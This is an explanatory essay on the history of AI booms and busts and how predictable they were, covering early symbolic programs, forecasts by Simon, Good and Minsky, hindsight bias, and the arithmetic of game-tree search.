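# Historical cycles of AI optimism and pessimism, and how predictable they were

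## What an AI boom and bust is, and what predicting one requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, such as solving problems, learning and understanding language. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues used the name in a 1955 proposal to fund a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. Enthusiasm for the field has risen and fallen several times since. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress, usually after unmet expectations or technical limits. They define an AI summer as a period of high enthusiasm, investment and innovation.

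That definition of a winter combines several events: a method stops improving, people who hoped for more are disappointed, and a funder stops paying. Any of these can happen without the others, so it is hard to say whether anyone predicted a winter.

### The methods, and who paid for them

For most of its first thirty years, AI meant symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A programmer represents a logical formula or a chess position as a structure of symbols and writes rules for turning one structure into another. The program then has to find a sequence of steps that leads from the start to the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is called the combinatorial explosion. If thirty steps are possible at each point and the goal is ten steps away, there are 30^10 sequences to try, about 590 trillion.

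Heuristic search tries to get round this explosion with what the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) calls "efficient but fallible rules of thumb" about which steps look promising. A rule that keeps three of the thirty options at each step leaves 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of ten steps, which a computer can manage. But at twenty steps the same rule leaves about 3.5 billion, so it slows the explosion without stopping it. It may also discard the one step that mattered.

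Another way to keep a search manageable is to shrink the task. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had programs act in tiny simulated worlds, such as a table with a few blocks on it. The search was tractable in these worlds, whereas a general-purpose program would have run out of time and memory. Solving a small demonstration problem like this, often called a toy problem, shows that a method can work, but much of the argument over AI's prospects has been about how far such results extend to larger problems. Expert systems, a later kind of symbolic program, narrowed the task to a single field, such as the diagnosis of blood infections, and applied rules that their builders gathered from human specialists.

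A neural network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The perceptron, an early version, multiplies each input x by a weight w and outputs yes if the sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the sample data better. Later networks have many layers of units between input and output, which is why the approach is called deep learning. The method for training them depends on large amounts of data and computer power, as Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

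The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, but later funding was largely military. The US Air Force and Navy supported early work at the RAND Corporation, Carnegie Institute of Technology and MIT. From 1962 the main funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the research agency of the US Defense Department. According to the National Research Council, one large ARPA project at MIT spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and that most of this money went to MIT and Stanford without formal competitive review.

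Haigh gives three reasons why the field was so vulnerable to changes in attitude at government agencies. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, their computers were very expensive, and for decades they had little to sell that might have attracted other sponsors. A policy change at one agency could therefore look like a judgment on the whole field.

### Three measures of optimism

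Optimism about AI can be measured by what researchers forecast, by what funders spend, or by how many people work in the field.

The best-known forecasts concern human-level AI, roughly a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. But forecasters have predicted dates for quite different things. A 1972 survey asked computer scientists when machines would have the intelligence of a human adult. The mathematician I. J. Good described a much more capable machine in 1965, an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

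The surviving forecasts are also a poor sample of what people believed, because for long stretches they come mostly from people who liked making forecasts. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) sorts 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something like it. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers in the field gave no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write one down. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

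Funding is better documented, though the records are imperfect. According to figures reproduced by the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but well over half of it was for applied work, and the Council calls such budget categories somewhat arbitrary. The sources of funding have also changed. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites an estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, so a DARPA budget cut that would have crippled the field in 1970 would presumably matter far less now.

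To measure how many people are involved in AI, one can count members of professional societies, doctorates awarded or conference attendees. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Attendance is an imperfect measure of research effort, because by the mid-1980s the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show.

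The measures did not rise and fall together. Federal funding was still rising two years after attendance peaked, from $252 million in 1986 to $274 million in 1988. The forecasts differed even more sharply from the spending. The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, though that period included one of the largest investment booms in the field's history. Someone who judged the mood of 1984 by such forecasts would have missed the boom. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful, narrow expert systems.

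### The periods as usually named

Most accounts divide the history roughly like this.

| Period | Usual dates | Leading method | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enthusiasm | 1956 to about 1973 | Symbolic AI and heuristic search, with perceptrons as a rival | Founders forecast human-level machines within decades; military money flows freely |
| 1970s downturn (disputed) | about 1974 to 1980 | Symbolic AI | Some funders withdraw or ask for practical results; forecasts become cautious |
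| 1980s boom | about 1980 to 1987 | Expert systems | Companies and governments invest heavily |
| Late-1980s bust | about 1987 to the mid-1990s, or to about 2010 | Expert systems lose favour; statistical methods grow | The market for AI products collapses and grants become harder to get |
| Current boom | since 2012 | Deep neural networks | Investment and use reach a scale with no precedent in the field |

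Haigh argues that the 1970s downturn was not a winter, since the research community kept growing through it. The late-1980s bust has a clear start but no agreed end. Senator says it was over by the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a two-decade slump.

Charts of AI's ups and downs are no more exact than this, though they look it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen gathered sixteen published charts and rescaled each so that its highest point became +10 and its lowest −10. The combined chart shows a winter from 1995 to 2010. Yet research on the Semantic Web, an attempt to mark up web pages so that programs could reason about them, boomed between 2000 and 2010, and this boom appears in none of the charts. The rescaling also removes any information about how large the booms and busts were. The combined chart therefore records only when the people who drew the originals, mostly long afterwards, thought AI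 had been doing well or badly. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen prefer to see the history as many overlapping cycles, one for each technique.

The usual model of a single cycle is the hype cycle, which the firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It adds a bell-shaped curve of expectations to an S-shaped curve of technical maturity. Expectations rise sharply before the technology can do much, then collapse while the technology is still improving, so the sum of the two curves has a peak, a trough and then a plateau. The model describes expert systems fairly well, but it doesn't specify when each stage will happen, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen find that research on it offers firms and investors little guidance on when to enter or exit.

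Senator lists two ways a boom can end besides disillusionment. Interest may deflate slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, which he calls realism. Or the technology may meet or exceed expectations and transform the world, as he thinks the internet did, which he calls explosion. So a boom is only weak evidence that a bust is coming.

### Four tests of a prediction

To call a downturn predictable is to claim that somebody could have forecast it for good reasons. A forecast supports that claim if it passes four tests:

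1. The evidence for it was available at the date of the forecast.
2. It was specific and dated.
3. It did better than a simple rule would have done.
4. Nobody picked it out afterwards because it came true.

Under the test of evidence, people who were right for bad reasons get no credit, and neither do later writers who explain a failure with results that nobody had at the time. Requiring a date rules out many famous remarks. In 1977 McCarthy said that the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years", a forecast that can't be proved too optimistic until 2477. Short-range forecasts, which fall due within about five years, are the most useful because people can check them while there is still time to change course.

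Forecasts of AI downturns should be compared with a simple rule because downturns are rare. By the conventional dates, only two began in the 70 years from 1956 to 2025, one in 1974 and the other in 1987. Someone who predicted every January that no downturn would start that year would have been right 68 times without knowing anything about AI. Predicting a downturn every January would have caught both, but with 68 false alarms. A forecaster has to do better than rules like these. The base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, gives a starting estimate of two in 70 for a downturn beginning in any given year, though one of the two is disputed.

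Picking out winners afterwards is the easiest of these mistakes to make. If twenty people each name a different year within the next twenty for some event, and the event happens in that time, one of them will have named the right year even if they were all guessing. People also pick out spectacular failures, because they are fun to quote. Muehlhauser went back to the original predictions and found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known early ones.

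### Hindsight bias

All four tests are harder to apply fairly once the outcome is known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that one had expected it more strongly than one did. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, measured it using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Afterwards, they asked the same students, who had not been warned, to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened.

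About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event a 20 per cent chance, and later thought it had occurred, remembered giving it about 61 per cent. The effect was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened, with only 57 per cent of them remembering lower odds than they had given.

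Hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from past events. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 30 per cent chance, it happened, and the forecaster now remembers saying 50. The forecaster resolves to prepare better for events with even odds, and is shocked again by the next 30 per cent event that happens. Fischhoff later wrote, in a passage quoted in the essay *Hindsight bias*, that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them put their own rules to "inordinately weak tests" and so find little reason to change them.

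Historians of AI are in a worse position than the students, because they made no forecasts at the time to check themselves against. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with the sceptics if he had done more than forty hours of reading in the 1960s, but might well have shared the optimism if he had done fewer than fifteen. He also admits that he will never know what it is like to read that decade's critics without knowing what came next. Written forecasts from the time are the best available protection against hindsight, so their dates and exact wording deserve close attention.

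### Stalling, disappointment and a cut in a given year

A prediction that a method will stall is a technical claim. Researchers can argue for it from how a search grows as problems get larger, or from a proof of what a network can't represent, and they can test it by trying the method on harder problems.

Disappointment also depends on expectations, because a method can keep improving and still fall short of what people were promised. The National Research Council judged that expert systems were "a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology", and that they gave valuable help to users who understood their limits. Predicting disappointment therefore requires knowing what buyers and sponsors believe, which technical papers don't report.

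A funding cut in a particular year is even harder to predict, because budgets also depend on wars, elections and the people in charge. Funders can cut money even while the method is doing well. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and its advisers set a target of 1,000 words under restricted conditions. A system from Carnegie Mellon University came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests, people disputed the results, and ARPA closed the programme without the follow-on it had intended. IBM and others kept investing, and work from the same Carnegie Mellon effort later led to successful dictation software. A sceptic could therefore have correctly predicted the end of ARPA's funding while wrongly believing that speech recognition was a dead end.

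Even where stalling does lead to disappointment and then to cuts, a forecaster should be less confident in the whole sequence than in any single step. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that a method will stall, a 70 per cent chance that sponsors will be disappointed if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that disappointed sponsors will cut funding in the year named. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 11 per cent, which excludes cuts that come about in other ways, as in speech recognition.

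## 1955–1970: the first programs and the forecasts drawn from them

Most of the famous early forecasts of human-level AI came from people who had written some of the first AI programs or watched colleagues write them. Whether their forecasts were reasonable depends on what those programs did.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The four men who gave the field its name promised rather little in print. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study" in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. Their seven topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity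 and machines that improve themselves.

The Dartmouth proposal gave no date for a machine of human ability. Its one forecast was that a carefully selected group could, in one summer, make a significant advance on at least one of the problems it listed, and it didn't define "significant". According to a report cited by Muehlhauser, McCarthy told a 2006 conference that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than the group had thought.

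In the proposal, the four also conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, progress depended mostly on new ideas, whose timing is much harder to predict than that of faster machines.

### The Logic Theorist

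Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the first program to support the conjecture, at least for one narrow task. They had wanted to begin with chess. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), the three looked for something simpler, tried geometry, and settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and on 9 August 1956 a computer running it found its first proof, of theorem 2.01.

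By that theorem, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. In symbols it is (p → not-p) → not-p, where the arrow means "implies". The proof starts from the axiom (p or p) → p. Replacing p with not-p gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. *Principia* defines A → B as "not-A or B", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as p → not-p, which gives the theorem.

The Logic Theorist found such proofs by working backwards. It began with the target formula, T, and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that substitutions would turn into T. If there was none, it looked for a known formula of the form A → T and made A its new target. It could also prove A → C by finding a known formula A → B and then trying to prove B → C. Each target could lead to several more, so the program used rules of thumb to decide which to pursue.

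The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a score also given in History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the book's. The team published the results in February 1957 as *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*.

The theorems given to the Logic Theorist were elementary, and it failed to prove 14 of them. But nobody had written the proofs into the program, and until then most people had used computers for arithmetic. Others had described chess-playing programs but had not run them. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) wrote that "a running program is the moment of truth," and he thought the Logic Theorist became influential largely because it worked on a real machine.

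### The General Problem Solver

All of the Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon studied a record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems, and extracted a method they hoped was general, which they called means-ends analysis. A program using this method compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, chooses an operation that usually reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the operation can't be applied yet, the program sets a new goal of changing the situation so that it can.

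Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The main difference between the start and the goal is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which a flight would reduce. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so reaching the airport and buying a ticket become new goals, to be pursued in the same way.

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the method into a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces its record of a small puzzle, which is to turn the formula "R and (not-P → Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

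1. R is on the left of the starting formula and on the right of the goal. One rule swaps the two sides of an "and", which gives "(not-P → Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match, but the left-hand sides differ, because one has an arrow and the other an "or". The program tries a rule that converts between "or" and "and". The rule doesn't apply to an arrow, and making it apply would be no easier than the problem it was supposed to help with, so the program rejects it.
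3. Another rule turns A → B into "not-A or B". Two "nots" cancel, so the formula becomes "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. The swapping rule also works on "or", and gives "(Q or P) and R".

The program made one false start here and recovered from it without trying every rule in every order. The method contained nothing specific to logic, so it could also solve other kinds of puzzles once a person supplied the possible situations, the operations, and a table of which operations reduce which differences. This generality made GPS the best evidence at the time that general principles of problem solving existed.

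However, GPS's programmers had to decide what to put in those lists, which is often the hard part of a problem. Simon recalled that the program also tended to "burrow into a deep pit of successive subgoals", with no way for its higher levels to regain control.

### Checkers and geometry

Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on machine learning in his spare time, and in February 1956 he demonstrated on television a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). To choose a move, it looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, usually at least three moves deep, and scored each resulting position. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. If one move could lead to scores of +50 or −20 and another to +7 or +4, the program would choose the second, which guarantees at least +4.

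*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that scored board positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces, and learned by adjusting the weights. The program played against itself. One side, Alpha, changed its weights during the game whenever looking ahead gave a position a different score from the weighted sum. The other side, Beta, kept its weights fixed during the game but took over Alpha's if Alpha won, so Alpha faced a stronger opponent after each win.

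Samuel's checkers program still played rather badly after 14 games. During the next seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the 28th game it was approaching better-than-average play. Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat its own author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. But his program still couldn't win one elementary ending with two kings against one. It chose from a list of 38 board features that Samuel had written, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

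Progress did not continue at that rate. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described the program as greatly improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters". Samuel's unfinished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), admits that the learning had soon approached a plateau and that even players below master strength had discovered how to lead the program into positions it handled very badly. Nobody could have known about the plateau in 1959, but the program's improvement from very poor to above average over 28 games didn't show how far it still was from champion level.

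Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, also from IBM, combined backward search with a diagram. To prove that two lines were equal in length, for example, it might look for congruent triangles that had those lines as matching sides. It first checked each pair against the diagram and dropped any that were plainly not congruent, so it avoided trying to prove many false statements. By about 1960 the program had produced more than fifty proofs. Gelernter doubted that any but the brightest high-school students, given the same preparation, could have found the hardest of them.

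### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as production schedules, and Simon argued that computers would soon take on problems that its methods had left to the judgment of managers. He delivered the talk alone, but Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage with the predictions. Within ten years, Simon said:

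1. "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative descriptions of them.

Each prediction extended something a program had already done. Simon had just told the audience about the Logic Theorist, several computers that knew the rudiments of chess, and a machine at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. A "competent judge" had told him that the music was aesthetically interesting. His team was also using the Logic Theorist to predict how people solve problems. The prediction about psychology seems less odd in light of a paper from the following year, in which Newell,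 Shaw and Simon (1958) treat a program as a theory of the person whose thinking it imitates. Experimenters can test such a theory by using it to predict which problems the person will solve and how long each will take.

Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and GPS barely existed, since its first flowchart dated from the month before. But he told the audience that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. In a "visible future", he said, the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this claim, the most ambitious in the talk, but Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions that Simon probably meant the next few decades.

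The four forecasts are better than most that followed because they have a deadline and anyone can check who holds the chess title. The music prediction is much vaguer, since Simon named no critics and no test. None of the four was short-range, so a sponsor who believed them in 1957 had no agreed result to check in 1960 or 1962.

### What Simon meant by "any work"

In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this sentence without its context, a discussion of which jobs humans would still hold in 1980. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its relative advantage is greatest.

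A machine might be ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving a bulldozer. If machines are scarce, more work gets done when they keep the books and people drive the bulldozers. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved handling rough physical surroundings, solving some kinds of problems with no set procedure, or providing services that depend on meeting face to face.

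Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all. Simon is often misread as expecting nobody to have a job by 1980, and the passage rules that out. But it is consistent with his technical claim, because comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything. Simon separated the two points himself, introducing one with "Technologically" and the other with "Economically". Read literally, the technical forecast was badly wrong in 1980.

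### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in this period, and usually said how unsure he was.

| Written | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: between about 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines of human ability that redesign themselves and set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "more probable than not" before the end of the century |
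| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 estimate assumed that someone would build such a brain within a hundred years, which Good thought likely. The forecasts in the table are for slightly different machines, but the dates clearly got later. Good's central date moved from 1979 in the 1959 forecast to 1994 in the 1970 forecast, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. The change came after 1962. His 1965 and 1970 forecasts are consistent, since most of the 1970 range, 1984 to 2004, falls before the end of the century.

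In 1962 Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, about $500 million, and allowed for an error of a factor of ten either way. His date of 1978 was explicitly a guess, and the argument about lizards doesn't support it. But he had noticed that abilities shared by all animals might be harder to build than the ability to play draughts.

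### Minsky, and the disputed quotation in Life

Minsky's early forecasts were less exact. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he sounded more certain. He was convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain "outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

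Life magazine published a much bolder forecast attributed to Minsky on 20 November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and expecting it to become a genius within months of reaching that level. Other researchers supposedly found this too optimistic and said it would take fifteen years.

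Minsky denied the quotation in Darrach's article. Histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but the team had never demonstrated the robot for him because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

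The case against the quotation is strong but incomplete, because Muehlhauser found no copy of the rebuttal. Minsky's later account of his own views is also doubtful. He remembered sharing McCarthy's opinion that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981, and the opinion fits poorly with Minsky's confident 1967 forecast. That forecast appears in Minsky's own book, so it is the most reliable evidence of what he believed around 1970, and it shows that he was optimistic even if the Life quotation is inaccurate.

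Some other expectations from the period are known only secondhand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together in the meantime. He expected that period to last about fifteen years, but allowed that it might be "10 or 500".

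### From the programs to the dates

None of these forecasters published a calculation showing how they got from the programs to a date. Simon cited existing programs and the speed of research. He and his colleagues seem to have reasoned that researchers had found general principles of thought, that chess was a fair test of those principles, and that computers were improving quickly.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) supported the belief in general principles. It kept its problem-solving method separate from its description of the task, and the method was based on observations of a person solving problems. It was reasonable to conclude that one procedure could handle several kinds of problem.

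Extending this to everything a manager does was much less reasonable. Simon called a problem ill-structured if its variables were words or symbols, if its goal was vague, or if nobody had a practical algorithm for it. Proving a theorem qualified because it involved symbols and seemed to need guesswork, but its goal is clear, and a program can check whether it has found a proof. By contrast, drafting a sick-leave policy or judging a school system, two of Simon's examples, requires deciding what counts as success, a difference anyone in the audience could have noticed in 1957. Of the programs he listed, only the one that composed music came near such a problem, and it followed the rules of counterpoint.

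Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled that the first AI researchers expected the essence of great chess playing to be the core of human intellect, so its principles would carry over to other work. Chess was an attractive test because it demands planning, has more possible games than any computer can examine, and produces a clear winner. But a machine doesn't necessarily need general intelligence to play well just because people do. Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed out that many brilliant players are unexceptional in other ways, and that many brilliant people play badly.

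Samuel gave a more practical warning in 1959. He had chosen a game because it removed many of the complications of real life, and one of his requirements was that the rules be definite and known. He wrote that many "problems of economic importance" did not meet this requirement. He therefore forecast only that learning programs might eventually be worth their cost on real problems, and he gave no date.

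Computers did become faster, as expected, and this eventually decided the chess prediction. But expecting faster computers was of limited use in predicting when human-level AI would arrive if, as the Dartmouth group thought, the shortage was of programs. In 1961 Minsky considered it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Samuel's program ran on the 704, which was about 2.9 million times slower than a 2015 smartphone. Faster hardware would also help less than it seemed if the number of steps to search grew even faster.

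Simon had about three years of evidence on the speed of research. Newell had committed to the subject in the autumn of 1954, after hearing about a program that recognised letters and other patterns, and by the end of 1957 the field had programs that proved theorems and played checkers, as well as the outline of GPS. That must have looked very fast to the people doing the work. But researchers begin with problems they think they can solve, so the first three years were a poor guide to the next ten. In fairness to those who believed Simon, studies showing how badly experts forecast, such as Philip Tetlock's of 2005, did not exist yet.

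### How the four predictions turned out

When the ten years ended in November 1967, none of the four predictions had come true. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position. By then IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon had been right that a machine could do it, but the win came thirty years after his deadline.

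The theorem Simon predicted came almost sixty years late. An earlier candidate was the Robbins conjecture, a long-standing but specialised question in algebra, which a computer proved in 1996. A clearer case came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge's own account, quoted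 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), is that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the Erdős result fits Simon's wording better.

Deep Blue won using the kind of look-ahead Samuel had used, with vastly more computing power. Neural networks produced the mathematical results, but they had little part in the work Simon described in 1957.

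| Prediction | Due | When met | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | November 1967 | 1997, by defeating the champion in a match; Deep Blue never held the title | Very fast search on special-purpose chips, with a scoring formula tuned by experts |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | November 1967 | 2026 | Large neural networks |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | No agreed date; arguably the 1990s, when David Cope's program imitated classical composers well enough to convince many listeners | Recombining patterns from existing scores |
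| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | November 1967 | Not met, though this approach dominated research on problem solving until the mid-1990s | Simulation of human thinking by symbolic programs |

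## 1950–1965: what the results already showed about harder problems

The arithmetic that made Simon's chess forecast doubtful was seven years old when he gave it. In a typical chess position, a player has about 30 legal moves and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, which makes about 30 × 30 = 900 sequences of two moves. In general, b choices at each of d steps give b^d sequences.

Suppose a computer examines 1,000 positions a second, a round figure chosen for illustration. Counting each side's turn as one move, a full search would take this long:

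| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.4 days |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years |

Each extra move multiplies the search time by 30, so searching one move further in the same time requires almost five doublings of the computer's speed. If speed doubled every two years, the program could search one move further each decade. The optimists of the 1950s were right to expect much faster computers, but a program that searched this way would gain little from them.

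Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, applied the same reasoning to a whole game. He assumed 40 moves by each player and roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, which gave 10^120 possible games. He wrote that a machine calculating one game per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10^106. Perfect play was therefore out of reach, so he aimed only for skilful play. Even looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would need over 16 minutes per move and would still play weakly.

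The size of b also explains why success at checkers was a poor guide to chess. By 1965 Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that checkers has only two kinds of move, that captures are compulsory and that pieces block one another. A program could therefore explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep. If the rules left two options at each step, twenty moves would give about a million sequences, not many more than four moves of chess. A forecaster who compared the number of choices in each game would have expected success at chess to come long after success at checkers.

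### Ways to search less

Shannon saw hope for computer chess because people play with very little search. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one case Shannon cites, the master considered 44 positions. Shannon proposed that a program should follow checks, captures and threats, which leave the opponent few good replies, and drop most other lines early. He believed such a program would play "a fairly strong game" at roughly human speed. He also listed machines that could translate languages or carry out logical deduction among the possible developments of "the immediate future".

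Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games ruled out searching them all. He was still optimistic about computer chess, which was consistent with the estimate because it left open whether anyone could find good rules for deciding what to search.

Such rules have to be very reliable, because their mistakes compound. If a hypothetical rule keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the best line has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. A looser rule would make fewer mistakes, but the number of sequences would grow faster. According to Dreyfus, every chess heuristic known in 1965 either made such mistakes or let the number of sequences grow too fast. In 1955, Newell surveyed possible mechanisms for a chess program and wrote that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work". Two years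 later, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Alpha-beta pruning shortened the search with no risk of losing the best move, because it skips only positions that can't affect the program's choice. A small example in Shannon's paper shows how it would work, though Shannon didn't notice the method. The program has three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. After the opponent's best replies, the three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so the program should choose the first. Suppose the program has already scored the first move, and the first reply it checks to the second move scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because that reply already makes the second move worse than the first. If the first reply it checks to the third move scores −6, it can skip two more, and it will have scored five positions instead of nine.

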